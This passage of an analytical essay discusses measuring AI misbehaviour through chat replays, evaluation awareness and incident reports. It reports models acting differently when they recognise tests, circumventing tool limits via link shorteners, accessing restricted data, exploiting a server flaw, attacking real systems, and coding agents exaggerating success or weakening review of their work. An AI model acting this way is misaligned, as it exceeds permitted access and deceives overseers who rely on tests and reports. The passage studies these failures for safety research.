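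In a related experiment, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used public chats from 2023 and 2024 in place of recent private ones. The forecasts were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates of misbehaviour. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tool use and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Old chats contain few situations of that sort, so even running the right model on old chats can't show how it will behave in them.

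Like the exact simulation of the 6502 chip, a replay predicts by running the system, without describing it more simply. It can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't explain why the model misbehaves or predict what would happen with users unlike those in the sample. It can also miss rare events. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it.

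### When a model recognises a test

A test also differs from ordinary use if the model can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of records from each kind of conventional test as tests, but 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations and 5.1 per cent of those from replays.

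Recognition matters to a forecast only if it changes behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it treats as tests and 10 per cent of those it treats as real. It recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real situations for tests. Then

rate in tests = 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.9%

rate in real use = 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%

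The tests would underestimate the real rate about fivefold. If the 1 and 10 per cent were swapped, so that the model misbehaved more in situations it classified as tests, the tests would overestimate the real rate about sixfold.

Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding such awareness reduced it. In one experiment, researchers weakened activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more.

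Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap in long tasks where a model comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models they studied handled these worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted performance in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged a test's purpose in their written reasoning.

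The effect of testing depends on the model and on what it takes the test to be about, so a developer can't correct every test score by the same amount. Knowing how often a model recognises tests isn't enough to correct its scores either. Anthropic reported that such recognition seemed to affect a significant choice in 43 per cent of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model's behaviour look.

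### What incident reports can show

Incidents on real systems avoid part of this problem, since their consequences are real even when the model was taking a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes several kinds of incident. Claude reached data that a website had restricted to people who had an access token or had paid a fee. It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

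One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something, and it can also give testers something definite to look for. Anthropic, for example, describes its fictional case studies of misbehaviour as concrete examples that developers can build on to measure similar failures. But to calculate a rate from a list of cases, we also need to know how many times the model could have done the same thing and didn't, and how many cases nobody noticed.

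A count of incidents can mislead even when it is reported with a total, because the rate depends on which records the total includes. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It found three in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some runs, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million.

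Neither figure is the probability that Claude will break into a real system when it has the opportunity. All four cases came from cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude to attack a simulated target without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The most useful total to divide by would be the number of runs with that mistake, and the rate among those runs could be much higher than one in 47,000.

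The circumstances suggest that Claude attacked real systems because it took them for simulated ones. A report of the incident can't confirm this, but Anthropic's researchers tested it with an experiment. They altered one record to make it clearer that the target was not simulated and ran Claude Mythos 5 on the new version. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. At least for that record, then, a belief that the target was simulated can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This forecast is plausible, but the four incidents provide little evidence for it because it concerns different situations.

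To estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, researchers have to examine a sample of sessions that includes those in which nothing went wrong. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) did this for about 8,600 sessions in which language models wrote software. A language model used detailed written rules to check each session for cases where the programming model had exaggerated its success or, without permission, weakened the review of its work. It found severe cases of each in just under 2 per cent of sessions in a public collection. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, it found severe exaggeration in 0.1 per cent and no severe cases of weakened review in 3,671 sessions. Even if the checks missed nothing, the true rate of severe weakened review there could still be up to about 0.08 per cent.

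The two collections may differ in their models, users, tasks and rules for reviewing code, and any of these could explain the gap. Zhang also warns against comparing models within the data, because they worked on different sessions, which were not randomly assigned. A model might have a high rate because it received harder tasks. Separating the model's effect from the situation's would require giving several models the same tasks, much as Williams and colleagues replayed the same conversations with different models.
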